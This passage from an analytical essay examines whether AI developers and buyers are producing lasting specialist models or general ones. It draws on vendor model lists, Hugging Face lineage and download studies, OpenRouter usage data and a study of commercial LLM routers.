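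Replacing specialists often would also limit how far they drift apart. If the company fine-tunes each new base model as it arrives, its next biology model will be built from that base model, not from the previous biology model. What the old model learned in use will carry over only if the company kept the data or used the old model to train the new one.

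## What kinds of model families are developers and buyers producing?

If specialist models are worth what they cost, companies should be selling them and customers choosing them. Product lists, download counts and tests of buyers' software give some evidence of both. But a variety of models on the market doesn't necessarily show much specialization, because rival companies often build separate models for the same jobs.

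### What the leading companies sell

Anthropic's *Models overview* listed four current models in November 2026:

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Demanding reasoning and long tasks for agents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | Long-running coding and office work |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | Work that needs both speed and intelligence |
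| Claude Haiku 5.5 | From $0.10 / $0.50 | High-volume tasks, such as sorting and extracting data |

All four accept text and images, use tools and can handle a million tokens of context. Anthropic recommends Opus for most work, and Fable when Opus falls short. The laboratory-software company could use Opus for both coding and biology, and the list has no model made for only one of them. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* says the models balance intelligence, speed and cost differently.

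OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a similar range. Astra is the most intelligent model, Sol comes close for less money, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. Terra is a partial exception, because OpenAI recommends it specifically for interpreting images, operating a computer precisely and writing clearly. But people in many occupations need those skills. Google recommends one of its frontier models, Gemini 4 Carbon, for coding, finance, law, cybersecurity and science, and offers faster models for everyday work.

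Each company therefore keeps several sets of weights, but it divides work among them mainly by difficulty rather than by subject. Babbage described a similar division of labor in a pin factory, where lower-paid workers did the easier steps.

Product names are weak evidence that one model was built from another, though. Anthropic lists Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in one product line, but it could train each new Opus from scratch and keep the name.

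### Coding and reasoning models that gave way to general ones

OpenAI's first coding model, Codex, was a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for code. When OpenAI withdrew it in March 2023, Willison noted in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API* that people had been using it for many other purposes.

OpenAI returned to coding models in 2025. According to endoflife.date, a site where volunteers track release and shutdown dates, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex a day after GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.2-Codex a week after GPT-5.2. Its most recent coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, came out in February 2026. OpenAI shut down GPT-5.2-Codex after seven months and recommended a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a replacement. It will shut down GPT-5.3-Codex in April 2027 and recommends a general model to replace that one too.

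Something similar happened to models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI used to sell these as a separate series, which included o1 and o3. By August 2026, OpenAI's *Models* described o3 as "succeeded by GPT-5". Customers who want more reasoning from a GPT-6 model now change a setting instead of switching to a model with separate weights. GPT-5.6 Sol has also replaced OpenAI's models for long online research.

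These cases support the claim that specialists soon lose their lead, but less strongly than they seem to. OpenAI said in a 2026 *Deprecation notice* that it was retiring older models to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model. A company might drop a slightly better coding model just to shorten its list of models. It could also keep training coding specialists privately and distill them into its general model, as DeepSeek and NVIDIA do.

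OpenAI is also closing the service that lets customers fine-tune its models. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tunes from January 6, 2027. When OpenAI retires a model, it also shuts down every fine-tune of that model. A customer's fine-tune of a closed model therefore can't start a lasting line of models, even if it works well. OpenAI also promises only three months' notice before retiring one of its own specialized models, compared with six for a general model.

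### The specialists that remain

Between July and late November 2026, OpenAI released 22 models, according to endoflife.date's list. Ten were general models, six handled speech or live conversation, four made images and two were for cybersecurity. None was for law, medicine or any other occupation.

Google also has separate models for images, video, speech and music. These need different training data and often a different design, which may be why they have lasted better than coding models. What Google calls its "specialized task models" include a robotics line, whose current version, Gemini Robotics ER 2, reasons about space and time and plans a robot's actions.

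Of the three companies, only Google lists models for biology and medicine. MedGemma interprets medical text and images, and TxGemma makes predictions about possible treatments. Both belong to Gemma, Google's family of open models. MedGemma is a set of Gemma 3 variants, although Google has since released Gemma 4.

Cybersecurity is the one occupation for which all three companies offer separate models, but the main reason seems to be safety. The skills needed to find a flaw in a program also help people exploit it. Google offers versions of Gemini 4 Neon, Carbon and Argon for defensive security work, and only approved customers can use them. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes two levels of access for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue gives them general models with safeguards suited to defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives them dedicated cybersecurity models.

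Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may have had the same weights. In August 2026, Anthropic's document *Claude Fable 5* listed the same specifications and price for both. Fable 5 had safety classifiers that could decline a request, while Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to security defenders by invitation, did not. A classifier can be a separate program that checks a model's inputs and outputs, so adding one doesn't necessarily change the model's weights.

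### Two million open models

Anyone can publish a specialized model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on the site and used developers' labels to trace which were built from which.

IBM's language model Granite 3.1 has 146 recorded descendants across five generations. Of the 18 models that developers made directly from Granite, five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantized versions, which store the same weights less precisely to save memory. Quantizing a model makes it easier to run but doesn't specialize it. Only two of the five fine-tunes have descendants of their own. Many other families also have many models in few generations, although some lines reach nearly 40 generations.

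Laufer and colleagues measured how far models drift by comparing their labels, such as license, language and task, and giving rare labels more weight. Members of one family were more alike than random pairs of models. But two fine-tunes of the same model were, on average, more similar to each other than to their parent. If the changes were random, the two fine-tunes would be less similar to each other, because they are two steps apart and each is only one step from the parent. Developers must therefore tend to change their models in the same directions.

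Some of those changes look like specialization. The task label differed in 23% of parent-child pairs, and fine-tunes usually listed fewer languages than their parents and shifted strongly toward English. However, labels don't measure a model's weights or skill. A developer who fine-tunes a model on English text may list only English, even if the model can still write German.

Laufer and colleagues also found that merges were considerably rarer than fine-tunes, so developers who work separately seldom recombine what their models have learned.

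Most new derivatives of open language models are now based on one company's models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading open language models and the derivatives that developers make from them. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 69% of new derivatives, up from 1% in January 2024, and Meta's Llama was the base for 11%. The French company Mistral's share had peaked at 57% in December 2023, and Meta's reached 44% in August 2024.

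These rapid changes suggest that developers usually start again from a newer general model instead of extending an old specialist. But the evidence is incomplete, because Lambert and Brand count only derivatives of the models on their list and so would miss most specialists descended from other specialists. Qwen is also many ancestors rather than one, since its third generation alone has 66 models, and a small model's weights don't correspond to a large one's.

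### Which open models do people use?

Judging by downloads, use is concentrated in a small share of published models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Of 1.88 million models, the 851,000 with at least 200 downloads accounted for 97.6% of the total. Roughly half of all downloads went to 2,875 models, about 0.15% of those on the site.

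Longpre and colleagues describe a growing group of developers who adapt other people's models, but much of that work makes models cheaper to run. Use of quantization grew fivefold over the period they studied, while use of adapters and similar lightweight fine-tuning methods grew 1.4-fold.

Longpre and colleagues seem to contradict Lambert and Brand on one point. When they credited each download to the developer of the original base model, the share belonging to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than 50%. But Longpre and colleagues include image generators, for which online communities make adapters in many artistic styles, while Lambert and Brand cover only language models. Art plausibly supports more variety than coding, because customers want different styles and no single one is best.

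Models with under 10 billion weights received about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. This could mean people prefer small models for cheap, narrow jobs, but automated software tests also download small models repeatedly.

Paid use appears more concentrated in general models. On OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, two large general DeepSeek models handled 75.6% of the open-model tokens that Lambert and Brand recorded in June 2025. But the figures cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so they would leave out even a thousand specialized models with a few customers each. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because its users and selection of models are too limited.

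*State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter's data, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But it compared models of different quality, and stronger models usually cost more, so the result doesn't show what buyers would do if a cheaper specialist did their particular job equally well. Tomašev and colleagues' expectation that small savings will attract buyers to specialists could therefore still be right.

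### Do buyers gain by sending different tasks to different models?

Tomašev and colleagues also expected software to route each task to a suitable specialist. Companies already sell such routers, which are mainly meant to save money by sending easy questions to cheap models. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these routers in 14 settings, using 800 questions and tasks in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and office work.

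The baseline was a router that chose at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and the more expensive Claude Opus 5, with the odds set so that it cost the same as the router under test. None of the commercial routers beat it. The closest trailed by 1 percentage point, within the margin of error, and the worst trailed by 10.5.

Most of the routers sent nearly all the questions from one source to one model, as if each model had a specialty. Wang and colleagues tested whether the models really had specialties. They began with a formula that assumes they don't:

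P(correct) = σ(θᵢ − dⱼ)

where θᵢ is the general ability of model i, dⱼ is the difficulty of question j, and σ converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. They then added a term for specialization:

P(correct) = σ(θᵢ − dⱼ + pᵢ·fⱼ)

where pᵢ describes the model's particular strengths and fⱼ the question's features. Suppose a model's ability exactly matches the difficulty of two questions, one on biology and one on code. The first formula gives it a 50% chance on each. If it specializes in biology, the extra term might be 1 for the biology question and −1 for the code question, which makes its chances 73% and 27%.

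The second formula predicted the models' results only slightly better than the first, whereas it should have done much better if the models had strong specialties. Even when Wang and colleagues allowed for eight dimensions of strength, the average prediction error fell only from 0.27 to 0.24 on a logarithmic scale. This means the probability that the formula typically gave to the actual result rose from about 76% to 79%. The test was also generous, because the researchers could estimate a question's features from how other models had answered it, which a router in use can't do.

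General ability and price mattered much more. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 1.6 points below Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so other models could add little. Even a router with exact information about each question's difficulty would have gained at most 1 point from having more than two models to choose from.

One exception was an older and more varied set of 13 models, where choosing a model by the source of the question worked better than choosing by difficulty. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which specialization mattered among frontier models, which differ less in overall ability. They add that developers may later build more specialized models, which would make larger selections of models worthwhile.

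The study's main limitation is that it used models trained as generalists. It is good evidence that Claude, GPT and Gemini don't have hidden specialties, but it can't show whether a true specialist would help. A router that could send RNA sequences to a model like Biology-Instruction might do much better. The tasks were also single requests in English from public tests, so they couldn't measure the value of a specialist trained on a company's private records.

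### Specialization or rivalry?

Claude, GPT and Gemini have different weights mainly because three different companies trained them. Asking which models a single owner would keep if it had them all helps separate this kind of variety from specialization.

| Models | Main difference | Would a single owner keep them all? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable and Claude Haiku | Strength and price | Yes, while the small one saves a lot on easy work |
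| Claude Fable, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon | Owner | Probably not for their skills, though they make somewhat different mistakes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Sol | Focus on coding | No, since OpenAI is retiring the coding model |
| GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's image models | Type of output | Yes, until one model does both jobs well |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Safeguards and access | Yes, while open access seems too dangerous |

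Rivalry explains a lot of the variety in open language models too. Lambert and Brand's main list has 13 developers in China, nine in the United States and two in Europe. Few of these developers concentrate on one subject, so specialization can't easily explain why China alone has 13.

Buyers also switch between these developers quickly. Meta's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025 and had 27.2% by January 2026. Customers could hardly switch this fast if each model did a job the others couldn't.

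Governments can also keep model lines separate. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes how AI companies block access from certain regions for legal and security reasons, and how OpenAI warns that it may suspend accounts in unsupported countries. Unofficial resellers serve some of the excluded customers, but a country whose businesses can't rely on foreign models still has a reason to support its own, even if the new model offers no capabilities that the foreign ones lack.

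Open weights spread across borders much more easily. Licenses do little to keep their descendants separate, and are a weaker barrier than keeping the weights secret. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of derivatives had a different license from their parent. The changes usually went from restrictive terms to looser ones, and some may have breached the original license.

Competition between companies produces separate models, which can later specialize. Two similar general models may become less alike if one company serves mostly banks and the other mostly hospitals, and each trains its model on work its rival never sees. The owners could then have a reason to keep both models even after a merger.

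### What today's market can't show

The specialists most likely to last are the hardest to observe. If a drug company fine-tunes an open model on its own laboratory results, it has no reason to upload or announce the new model. It may download the base model once and use it for years. A provider can also serve many customers' adapters under one product name. Public lists therefore probably undercount specialists, and nobody knows by how much.

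The market also reflects unusually fast progress. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks later. If progress slowed, specialized models could stay useful for longer and become more different from the models they were built from.

Current products are even weaker evidence about far more capable AIs that keep learning on the job, because buyers have had almost no chance to choose between an AI with years of experience in one role and a single updated generalist.

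The evidence for a lasting lineage would be stronger if a company kept a biology model going through several generations of its general models and trained each version from the previous biology model. OpenAI's cybersecurity models, numbered 5.5, 5.6 and 6, come fairly close. But these numbers match those of its general models, which suggests that OpenAI makes each one from the latest general model rather than from the previous cybersecurity model.
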